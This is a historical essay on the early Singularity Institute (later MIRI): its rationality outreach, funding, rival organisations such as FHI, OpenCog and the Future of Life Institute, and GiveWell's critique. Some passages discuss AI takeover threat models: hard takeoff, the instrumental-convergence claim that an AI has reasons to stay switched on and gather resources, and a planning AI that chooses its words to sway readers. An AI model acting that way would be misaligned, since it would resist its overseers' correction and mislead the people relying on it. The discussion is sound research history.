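Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers, wrote in the discussion under her *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) that such people had to weigh evidence fairly on confusing and emotional questions, and then be willing to act on their conclusions. She warned that this willingness was useful only in someone who could already weigh evidence well. Most people reason poorly about distant and unfamiliar things, and a person who acts firmly on bad reasoning can do harm.

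This is a sensible description of what the cause needed, but it is much less clear that reading essays gives people these abilities. Yudkowsky's very long series of posts about reasoning on LessWrong may instead have attracted people who already reasoned unusually well, though this would have helped the institute just as much.

In February 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free novel in which Harry has learned to think like a scientist before he goes to wizard school. He finished it in March 2015. It reached people who would never have read a paper on AI, and according to Timelines Wiki at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first heard of the organisation through it. Most of the institute's appeals before 2005 cannot have brought in that many major donors.

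### The Visiting Fellows and the Center for Applied Rationality

LessWrong gave the institute a large group of interested readers, and the institute began inviting some of them to stay. In the summer of 2009, fifteen lived and worked together in a big house in Santa Clara. The institute then made this Visiting Fellows programme permanent. It covered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but paid no stipend. Most fellows stayed for two or three months.

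Fellows worked on whatever seemed useful. Some studied decision theory or what Salamon called "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Others edited the LessWrong wiki, wrote conference papers or helped build The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could enter their estimates about future technology and see what those estimates implied.

Salamon's invitation was very different from Yudkowsky's recruiting page for seed AI programmers, which he had written to scare people away. She knew of brilliant people who had not written to the institute because they doubted their ability, and she warned that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". Several people replied that Yudkowsky's page had put them off in this way. He conceded that Salamon and Vassar's other recruits were better than he was at working with people, and said the page was meant only for programmers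 on the final AI project.

A Swedish software developer described spending five weeks of his holiday on the programme in 2009, working on the Summit's website, The Uncertain Future and some papers. He then returned to the Bay Area to look for a programming job, so that he could donate part of his pay to the institute and help with its projects. Kaj Sotala was a fellow from April to July 2010, posted the appeal for the Tallinn-Evans challenge on LessWrong that December, and was on the research staff by the end of 2012.

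By then rationality training had become too big for the institute. In May 2012 the institute announced that a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), would take over this work. CFAR ran five workshops that year, including one for entrepreneurs and a camp for teenagers gifted in mathematics. The institute gave CFAR money and expected to lend it more.

Some donors were puzzled that the institute was asking for money for itself while helping to fund another organisation, CFAR. Yudkowsky replied under the institute's appeal that an extra dollar probably did slightly more good at CFAR at the time, but that he was close to recommending they flip a coin. He also wrote that CFAR "really really needs to succeed" for the institute to survive in the long term, and his backup plans mostly amounted to founding CFAR again.

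### Did it bring in donors and researchers?

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, thought the rationality work had clearly paid off. In his experience, people who found the institute through rationality were more useful on average than those who came through transhumanism or the singularity. People in the second group often reached conclusions about AI that seemed almost random to him, even after he had argued with them. If he was right, the Summit had been recruiting from the group that was less useful on average.

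But the exceptions he listed included donors who had given much of the institute's money. Thiel, Evans and Richard Schwall had all come to the institute through its writing on the singularity, and MIRI counts Schwall, Evans and Thiel's foundation among the dozen donors who have given it $500,000 or more. Evans was giving in 2004 and Thiel in 2005, before Yudkowsky began the Sequences. Those essays probably did more to bring in regular donors of hundreds or thousands of dollars, such as the readers who pledged $500 or $1,000 a month in the 2012 appeal.

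The rise in gifts after 2009 fits this account but doesn't prove it. LessWrong opened that year, but Tallinn also began donating at around the same time, and gifts fell by 12 per cent in 2011 while the site was still growing. Gifts rose by another 32 per cent in 2013, after the institute had given up the Summit, so by then it evidently had supporters who would give without a conference.

Something similar is true of researchers. Carl Shulman, another of Muehlhauser's exceptions, wrote or co-wrote three of the five papers the institute's fellows produced in 2009. He had taken part in one of Yudkowsky's AI-box games in August 2005, long before LessWrong. The new recruits mattered more later. In November 2012 Yudkowsky spent a week working with Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz on an open problem in Friendly AI, and they judged that they had made enough progress for one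 to three papers. Barasz was also one of the eight people who provided the matching money that winter.

Muehlhauser's way of judging recruits also carried a risk. He observed that people with good rationality skills were usually quick to accept the basic case about AI risk. But many of them had learned those skills from Yudkowsky's essays, which also argue for his views on AI. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence that the case was right, and a group chosen this way would be less likely to notice Yudkowsky's mistakes. Salamon seems to have seen this risk, because her invitation offered "bonus points" to anyone who differed from the typical LessWrong reader in a way that might help them notice something the institute was missing.

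### What it cost in research

In December 2012, the institute told donors that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years and was now ready to turn to research. That description is accurate for the years after 2005, but until 2004 the institute had mostly been designing an AI or working on the theory of Friendliness.

The institute's largest sacrifice was Yudkowsky's time. He had been its only full-time researcher, but he spent much of 2006 to 2009 writing about rationality, and then worked on a draft of the book and later the novel. Ben Goertzel was director of research from 2007 to 2010, but he had his own AI project to run. Four of the five talks the institute listed among its fellows' and staff's work for 2009 were at its own Summit. When Sotala posted the December 2010 appeal, he was pleased that the institute was "finally starting to get its paper-writing machinery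 into gear".

The institute's publishing then sped up. By the end of 2012 it claimed more than thirty research papers and counted eleven new publications that year.

Spending fell from $1.3 million to about $702,000 in 2013, when the institute no longer ran the Summit and CFAR was separate. Outreach did not account for the whole drop, since spending on salaries also fell, but the figures suggest that roughly half of the institute's budget had been going to things other than AI research. The Summit had been earning nearly $300,000 a year by the end, though, so it drew more on staff time than on donations.

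How bad this was depends on what the research would have achieved. Yudkowsky had said that the work was bogged down, and the institute had no solution to what he thought was the hardest part of Friendly AI. Three more years of him working on it alone might have produced very little. It was reasonable to try instead a programme that gave him colleagues who could check and extend his work, and by 2012 he had a few.

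The length of the detour is harder to defend. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he knew of no good way to raise more money or find more core researchers without rationalists, and told those who disagreed that "lots of stuff sounds easy if you haven't tried it". He had good grounds for saying this about money, having spent years failing to raise much. As for researchers, he admitted that with enough money it might be possible just to find suitable people and talk to them, "but I haven't tried it!" The institute could not have afforded a team, since its net assets at the end of 2010 were less than half of what it spent the next year. But a few visits to mathematics and computer science departments would have cost little, and he would have learned whether anyone there was interested.

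## What did other early organisations choose to do?

Several other groups expected much the same future as the institute, and some shared its donors, speakers and staff. They disagreed about whether people who worried about AGI should also build it.

| Organisation | Who paid | What it produced | Did it mean to build AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The institute (2000) | Individual donors | Designs, essays, conferences | Yes, once the theory was ready |
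| Foresight Institute (1986) | Members and other donors | Meetings, prizes, public debate | No |
| Adaptive AI (2001) | Its founder and investors | Commercial software | Yes |
| OpenCog (2008) | Novamente and the institute, at first | Open-source software | Yes |
| Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024) | James Martin's school at Oxford, later Open Philanthropy | Papers, books, policy advice | No |
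| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) | Donors and research grants | Academic research | No |
| Future of Life Institute (2014) | Elon Musk, later Vitalik Buterin | Grants, conferences, open letters | No |

### Foresight

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986. That year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. According to MIT Technology Review, the founders' stated goal was to organise discussion of what the technology would mean for society, since they were sure it was coming. Foresight did not plan to build the machines itself.

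The Foresight Institute's supporters paid for membership and received benefits in return. In September 2000 the institute planned a weekend in Palo Alto for 150 people. Members who gave at least $500 a year could have dinner with the speakers. Ten members could spend two hours with Vernor Vinge for an $80 donation, and those places were taken four weeks before the event. Most members worked in science or technology, but the institute's *Vision Weekend* also lists architects, ministers and full-time parents.

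Yudkowsky rushed out his technical paper in May 2000 for a Foresight gathering called "Confronting Singularity". He probably also learned about matching challenges from Foresight. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004*, its donors gave $50,000 by the end of January 2000 to earn a matching $50,000, and did the same with $35,000 a year later. The institute's own challenge in 2004 worked the same way.

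The institute would have done well to copy the membership fees too. Forty-eight people paying $500 a year would have covered Yudkowsky's old fellowship, whereas its monthly donors in spring 2004 were giving at a rate of $3,360 a year. But it had little to offer members until it began holding the Singularity Summits.

Foresight was very good at getting people interested in nanotechnology but had much less say in what they did about it. The United States government set up a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but most of the money went to materials science and very small devices. In 2003 the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that the machines Drexler had proposed were physically impossible. Drexler disagreed, but by 2004 he was on the margins of a field he had helped to start. The Singularity Institute faced the same risk with AI, because the people it persuaded might build something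 quite different from what it had in mind.

The Foresight Institute survived this disappointment by taking up other subjects, including AI safety. It now works through grants, events, prizes and fellowships. It took in $9.36 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, about six times as much as MIRI.

### The builders

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, founded Adaptive AI in 2001 to develop AGI as a business. This is the company, also called A2I2, for which Justin Corwin was seeking investors in 2004. Around 2008 Voss turned some of the company's work into automated agents that answer telephone calls for businesses. The agents brought in money because customers could use them without waiting for AGI, but they also gave his engineers a lot of work other than AGI.

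Ben Goertzel made some of the code from his company, Novamente, public. In 2008 Novamente and the institute provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on that code. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) called the institute's help "instrumental" in getting OpenCog started.

The institute was helping to pay for OpenCog, which is hard to reconcile with its policy of May 2004. Goertzel wanted OpenCog to become an AGI, and nobody had proved that this would be good for humanity. The institute may have thought that OpenCog was too far from success to be dangerous. Or Tyler Emerson, who was running the institute, may have cared less about the policy than Yudkowsky did. The funding also helps explain why Peter Thiel remembered the institute as trying to speed AI up.

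The support shrank after Michael Vassar took over from Emerson. Goertzel had become the institute's director of research while it was funding OpenCog, but he wrote that he never directed any of its other research. He gave up the title some time after the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and stayed on as an adviser.

### The Scary Idea

Goertzel published his essay on 29 October 2010, after a post about his AI work drew many hostile comments. Readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they believed it would otherwise kill everyone. One compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust.

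He used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that someone has proved safe, is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and couldn't find a clear argument for this claim, so he assembled one from what people around the institute usually said:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
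2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so fast that people can't stop it.
4. Unless its designers had proved it friendly, an AGI that did this would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if all four claims were true. He found the first fairly plausible, though he could have challenged it more, since programmers don't pick minds at random. He thought human values were robust, because they had already changed a great deal over history and taken many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some AGI had very obviously shown the intelligence of a clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of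 how likely the fourth claim was and thought researchers would have to learn this from early systems.

Goertzel's case for building AGI depends mostly on gradual progress. If AGIs spend years at the level of a toddler or a laboratory assistant, people can watch how their values develop while mistakes still do little harm. He therefore wanted researchers to build such systems, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and work out a theory from the results. Humanity, knowing far more than anyone did in 2010, could then decide together whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

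He also doubted that the institute's alternative could work. A proof about a program applies to an idealised computer, but real computers obey physical laws that scientists may later revise. Someone would also have to define "safety" as a precise mathematical goal, although human values are vague, changeable and hard to put into words. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable computers would be partly unpredictable. He thought GOLEM, a design he had sketched, came closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed too much computing power for anyone to build.

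Goertzel also saw a downside to delaying AGI, because he expected it to help cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. He was more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

The institute's history gave his argument some support, since after ten years of theory it had no design it was willing to build.

### The institute's reply

The main reply followed from Yudkowsky's earlier argument that programmers would get only one attempt at setting a self-improving AI's goals. A toddler AGI might behave well because it was weak and its makers could correct it. In that case, they could learn little from its behaviour about what it would do once it was no longer weak and they could no longer correct it.

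The institute wanted proofs partly because a self-improving AI might rewrite itself thousands of times, and small risks add up. Suppose that each rewrite has one chance in 1,000 of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that they are still intact after 1,000 rewrites is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Testers could easily miss such a rare error in any single rewrite, but a proof could rule it out if its assumptions held. This doesn't answer Goertzel's point that nobody knew how to state the goal. Yudkowsky also considered that a very hard problem.

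In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, began a written debate with Goertzel. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they started by agreeing that involuntary death was bad and that technology could prevent it, that people could enhance themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity was already on a risky course. Their disagreement about strategy depended largely on how much warning they thought people would get before an AGI became too powerful to correct.

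So far there has been more warning than the institute expected. AI systems have improved over many years, and researchers have learned a lot about how these systems fail by studying working ones, as Goertzel predicted.

The last step of Goertzel's plan has gone much worse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Many well-known researchers signed it, but the leading companies carried on. Goertzel had listed a pause among humanity's options, but later in the same essay he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, people could learn from early systems that the next ones will be dangerous and still not stop to act on it.

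OpenCog did little to settle the argument, because it never became capable enough. In 2017 Goertzel helped to start SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs, and its developers later worked on OpenCog Hyperon, a rewritten version of OpenCog. The most powerful AI systems came from companies that trained very large neural networks, which no small open-source project could have afforded to do. Goertzel was largely right about how people would learn to make AI safer, but they learned it from these neural networks rather than from the kind of AI he was building.

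### Oxford

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with money from James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing who had paid for a new school at the university. Anders Sandberg, who had endorsed the Singularity Institute in its May 2004 bulletin, spent many years at FHI and wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, when it closed. Sandberg (2024) thought the most surprising thing about FHI was that it ever started. Academic funders like prestige, a track record and a clear home in one discipline, and FHI had none of these. Oxford initially set it up for three years.

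Martin's school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were endangering themselves by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Private donors gave about £760,000 before 2016. This adds up to roughly £4.2 million, or £380,000 a year, about $600,000 at the exchange rates of the time. The institute spent $644,669 in 2010. FHI also had some research grants not counted here, but the two organisations were not very different in size.

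Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders from 2000 to 2012. That description fits the institute much better than FHI, which got about 60 per cent of its money up to 2016 from Martin's school.

FHI published much faster than the Singularity Institute. Between November 2005 and July 2007, with a director and three salaried researchers, it produced 40 journal papers and five books. The institute claimed just over thirty research papers for its first twelve years.

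Many of FHI's early papers had little to do with AI, though. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg quotes someone at FHI who wrote that without enough private money they had to "chase academic funding pots" and do some less important work. FHI's researchers also had to produce work that other academics could recognise as scholarship, partly because outsiders sat on its appointment panels. So in return for Oxford's name, they had less time than the institute's staff to work on whatever they liked.

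FHI lent the institute some credibility. Yudkowsky contributed chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on the subject. Yudkowsky also wrote most of the Sequences on *Overcoming Bias*, which began as a group blog connected with FHI.

### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom started writing about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became his most influential book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind also spoke. The book came out in 2014 and reached the New York Times bestseller list.

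The book relies on two claims that Bostrom had already set out in a 2012 paper. One, which he named the orthogonality thesis, is that a very clever AI need not be kind. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by around 2003. The other, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many different goals give an AI the same reasons to stay switched on, keep its goals and acquire resources. For example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips can make more of them if nobody turns it off. Sandberg credits FHI with formalising ideas that were already circulating in the small AI safety community.

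Oxford's name surely helped these ideas reach people who would not have read a mailing list, but *Superintelligence* was also well timed. Neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images two years earlier, which gave readers a new reason to worry about AI, regardless of who was writing. The institute had been making its case for most of a decade before that, when AI looked much less impressive.

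In 2010 Goertzel had named Bostrom as one of the knowledgeable people who did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later he replied to Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a journal article with the same main title as Bostrom's book. He interpreted Bostrom as arguing that AI might be a major existential risk and that governments should regulate it heavily, perhaps allowing only a few approved researchers to work on it. Goertzel had called the Scary Idea harmless as long as few people believed it, and Bostrom's bestseller made it much less likely that the number of believers would stay small.

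FHI did not require its staff to agree with Bostrom. Drexler joined in 2011, and in 2019 he published a long report criticising the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He expected companies to build many separate AI services, which could do most of the same work with less risk.

### Why FHI closed

FHI's money problems ended after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty and more than three times what FHI had received from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors in its first decade. At its peak FHI had about 40 staff.

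FHI couldn't spend the £13.3 million fast enough, and a large part of it remained unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds at all. One administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

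FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other researchers left when their contracts ended. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

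This is FHI's account, and it doesn't explain why the faculty wanted the freeze. Sandberg warned that his account would not be unbiased, but he accepted some of the blame. He wrote that FHI had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, and kept its informal habits after it had grown too big for them.

### Tallinn's second generation

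Tallinn was already donating to the institute when he helped start two organisations of a different kind. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set it up and became its first executive director.

Cambridge's centre studied several kinds of existential risk. This gave it more potential funders and colleagues, but only part of its work addressed AI, the danger that worried Tallinn most.

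In March 2014 Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute was independent of any university. It used famous people, meetings and grants to interest existing researchers in AI safety, and did not try to build AI or hire a large research team. At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 it circulated an open letter on AI safety, which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed.

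Musk then gave $10 million for research, about three and a half times what the Singularity Institute received in gifts from 2009 to 2012. The Future of Life Institute awarded $7 million of it that year to 37 projects, an average of about $190,000 each. FHI's researchers got $1.8 million, roughly a quarter of the amount awarded.

The Future of Life Institute's grants were a quick way to enlarge the field. The Singularity Institute had spent years trying to turn its readers into researchers, while the Future of Life Institute could fund people who already had laboratories, students, and colleagues who could check their work. But these people would mostly propose projects similar to their existing work, and a short grant gave them little reason to stay with the subject once the money ran out.

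### Independence and its price

FHI had better credentials than the institute and, in its last years, more money than it could use, yet MIRI, the institute's successor, outlived it. The obvious difference is that FHI belonged to a university faculty that could close it, and MIRI did not. Independence had helped the institute from the start, since it could employ Yudkowsky for his ideas even though he had no degree. Sandberg complained that Oxford made it practically impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. But an appointment panel that would have rejected Yudkowsky might also have asked for evidence that he was making progress, and the institute had nobody to do that.

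Voss and Goertzel had working software to learn from, which neither the institute nor FHI had. But they lacked the money to make it powerful enough to test the important claims, and a company that raised enough money would have had to satisfy its investors.

The Future of Life Institute relied on a few extremely rich donors instead of a university faculty or investors. In 2021 Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, so it no longer had to worry about its next fundraising appeal. It could then campaign against the leading AI companies, which would have been much harder for a group that hoped to get money or computers from them.

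## Was the institute a good use of donors' money?

The charity evaluator GiveWell was the first outside organisation to study closely whether the institute used donations well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007, began meeting the institute's supporters that year. By May 2012 he had read most of Yudkowsky's essays, interviewed the staff and argued with Jaan Tallinn by email, and he advised donors not to give to the institute. He later changed his mind about the danger from AI, but he did not withdraw all his criticisms of the institute.

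### GiveWell's first answer

GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could grow with more money. The institute had no such programme to show, but GiveWell's readers kept asking about it. In a short GiveWell post from June, *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky told them that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

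A reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether, for someone who cares about total welfare, a charity that reduced the risk of extinction even slightly must be better than any charity for people alive today. Another reader answered that this was true only if the charity's work was effective, since a group trying to prevent extinction might cause it. Karnofsky accepted Crowley's claim as stated, but thought people were much too quick to conclude from it that they should give to existential risk charities. None of the projects he had heard of seemed to him more likely to help humanity survive than ordinary good works, which give people more resources for dealing with any problem. He also noted that the usual arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts were about the world, the proposal or the people behind it.

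### Pascal's mugging

Supporters often told Karnofsky that he didn't need to find the institute convincing, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success made it the best charity. He called this a "Pascal's mugging", a term from Yudkowsky's own writing.

Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is a good enough reason to believe in God. In the mugging, a stranger asks you for $5 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. Suppose you think there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it. Paying then saves one expected life for $5. If you decide that the chance is a trillion times smaller, he can just as easily threaten a trillion times as many people. Anyone who always follows the expected-value formula will therefore give money to whoever claims the highest stakes.

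Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Karnofsky, replied under the GiveWell post that small probabilities are often worth acting on. A voter in an American swing state may have one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, but people don't usually dismiss voting on those grounds. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives among the people then alive, so a one in 10 million chance of achieving that is worth seven expected lives.

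Karnofsky answered that he would happily pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he had no sense of the institute's probability of success, except that it seemed very low. Beckstead suggested that he could at least set a minimum. Nobody knows how likely the copper market is to do really well in thirty years, Beckstead said, but the chance must be at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky said he couldn't name even a tiny minimum for the institute's chance of success.

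Beckstead's method works better for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe than for estimating the effect of a donation. A sensible person might well put the risk above one in a thousand. But a $1,000 donation could leave that risk unchanged or even increase it, so the donation's benefit has no obvious minimum.

The institute agreed with Karnofsky that a tiny chance of a huge impact was not a good reason to donate. Its staff told him in 2011 that others might argue from tiny probabilities on their behalf but that they did not, and Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that they thought the probability of a large impact was not tiny. The institute therefore had to show that its own work was reasonably likely to help.

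### No plans for more money

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. They put the institute's spending at around $500,000 a year. The fellows cost about $15,000 a month, and four full-time employees, including Yudkowsky at about $80,000, earned a combined total of roughly $226,000 a year. The fellows and these salaries made up about four-fifths of the institute's spending.

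They said the institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. These rough figures seem to have been low. The institute's 2010 tax return shows higher income and spending, and a surplus slightly larger than Thiel's gift.

Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do more with substantially more money. Its representatives replied that they had no immediate plans for it, and the two ideas they raised had little to do with AI. They were thinking about better living and working quarters, and Michael Vassar wanted to start a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition.

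A donation that month would mostly have added to the institute's savings, which it had some reason to build because its reserves were small. But Karnofsky concluded that the institute wasn't yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors. He was unsure whether to tell existing donors to "hold" or "sell", in stock-market terms.

He also wanted evidence that the staff were unusually able, such as patents, successful products or anything else that many people had tried and few had managed. The staff said they had often changed direction, and cited Flare, Yudkowsky's abandoned programming language, as something that might have become impressive. They were wary of publishing discoveries that could help others build AGI, because they wanted a Friendly AI to come first.

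Karnofsky thought the institute could avoid this danger by working on something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation. The institute's caution looks better now, because the Google researchers who designed the transformer in 2017, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, first tested it on translation. But there is no sign that the institute was holding back a discovery of that sort, and its policy also meant that outsiders could not tell whether it had any dangerous insights.

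### Tallinn, Amodei and the bomb

The staff had named Jaan Tallinn as one of their two most impressive supporters, so Karnofsky called him on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, a physicist who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited version of the conversation, along with the six weeks of emails that followed.

Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research and valued the institute mainly for pointing out the problem. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who would rather search for a cure now than wait for a better time. Karnofsky thought it was too early to work on a solution, and compared doing so to trying to design Facebook before the internet existed.

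When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei objected that the comparison assumed far too much knowledge. There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, and the actions they thought would defuse it might set it off. He also suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might change everyone's ideas about intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups.

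Amodei's warning was sound. Neural networks began to overtake other methods the following year, and much of the progress came from large companies. Their systems had little in common with the hand-written seed AI of the institute's early papers. But Tallinn also chose his exception well, and he was right to be interested in start-ups, since DeepMind was one.

Most of the emails were about what Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI". It would predict the results of different plans and recommend one, as Google Maps recommends a route, and then do nothing more. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he thought would be hard to do and wouldn't tempt any reasonable person.

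Tallinn replied that hooking the AI up was the danger, because someone could write a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do next and then did it. His example was a program that repeatedly asked for the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program was probably easy to write. He was more worried that a greedy person would use the AI's advice to take over the world, and he said that such a person would have no use for a theory of Friendliness.

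By the end, Karnofsky and Tallinn knew where they differed. Karnofsky thought that if an AGI came suddenly, it would very probably be a tool like Google Maps. Tallinn gave that whole scenario less than a 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per cent. Each thought the other's forecast needed too many things to be true at once. Karnofsky noted that anyone can make a prediction sound as if it depends on many conditions, so counting the conditions settled very little.

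### Could experts make a Friendly AI safe?

Karnofsky published his full critique on LessWrong in May 2012. He had shown a draft to Muehlhauser, who replied that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

His first objection was that a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute built one and 100 of the world's ablest people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that codes are secure, and some of their proofs still fail, either because of a mistake or because they defined "secure" wrongly. The programmers of a Friendly AI could make the same errors. They might also specify exactly the values they had in mind, and those values might lead to terrible results. Or the AI might have a good goal but a false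 picture of the world, which nobody noticed until the AI had changed a great deal. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error could be fatal, and the plan allowed no trial run.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), to which Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman contributed. He wrote that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He thought that a proof that an AI's goals were stable would not make it safe, but that failure was certain without one. He added that most of the work lay in finding the right thing to prove. Muehlhauser said the institute had always maintained that its theory could only reduce the risk.

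Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90 per cent figure, so Yudkowsky was right to press him on it. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong. The institute expected humanity to have less time and to face a penalty for wrong guesses, so donors had little reason to be relaxed. Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity" shows that he has since become at least as pessimistic as Karnofsky was.

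### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He described two programs, an agent and a tool, that both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows, so they can leave out the instruction to act.

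The institute's staff had discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, but they usually pictured it as an agent locked in a box. Karnofsky's tool would have no goals of its own and no reason to deceive anyone. It could help people design a safe agent later, and would probably make all earlier theory obsolete. He therefore accused the institute of encouraging a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development. He thought that if its work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

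Yudkowsky replied that the calculation was not a simple step, because no program can check every possible plan. Computer scientists took about thirty years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves, and they did it by inventing new methods. A program that made superhuman plans for the real world would also have to invent methods, perhaps by writing its own code, and somebody would need to understand how it chose what to consider.

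Displaying the AI's reasoning was also a problem. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend a move, but its full reason was a search through a vast number of positions. If programmers told a planning AI to prefer explanations that people could follow, it would be choosing its words partly for their effect on the reader. Viliam Bur, a LessWrong reader, gave the example of a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die of it soon, and the patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

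Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact by applying it to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would work out AIXI's plan and print it in readable form. People would question the program, adjust it until the plan looked safe, and then carry out the plan themselves. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know what AIXI's internal models represented. The models only predict incoming data, so there was no known way to translate them into facts about people and objects. Nobody even knew how to give AIXI a goal about the outside world rather than its own inputs.

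This was the best technical point on either side, because Karnofsky's plan depended on people being able to read what the program had worked out. Yudkowsky was less convincing when he listed famous thinkers, from I. J. Good to Peter Norvig, who hadn't thought of tool AI as the obvious answer. That excused the institute for not discussing the idea earlier, but it wasn't evidence that the idea was bad.

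They also disagreed about what people would choose to build. Karnofsky thought that most software made suggestions to its users. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer doesn't ask before it moves data in memory, and that trading programs buy and sell shares too fast for anyone to approve each order. Muehlhauser warned that even if the first six teams built tools, the seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had already answered that a team reckless enough to do so would ignore Friendliness theory too. The world would then need ways to stop such a team, and the institute was not raising money for those.

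### How many things had to be true?

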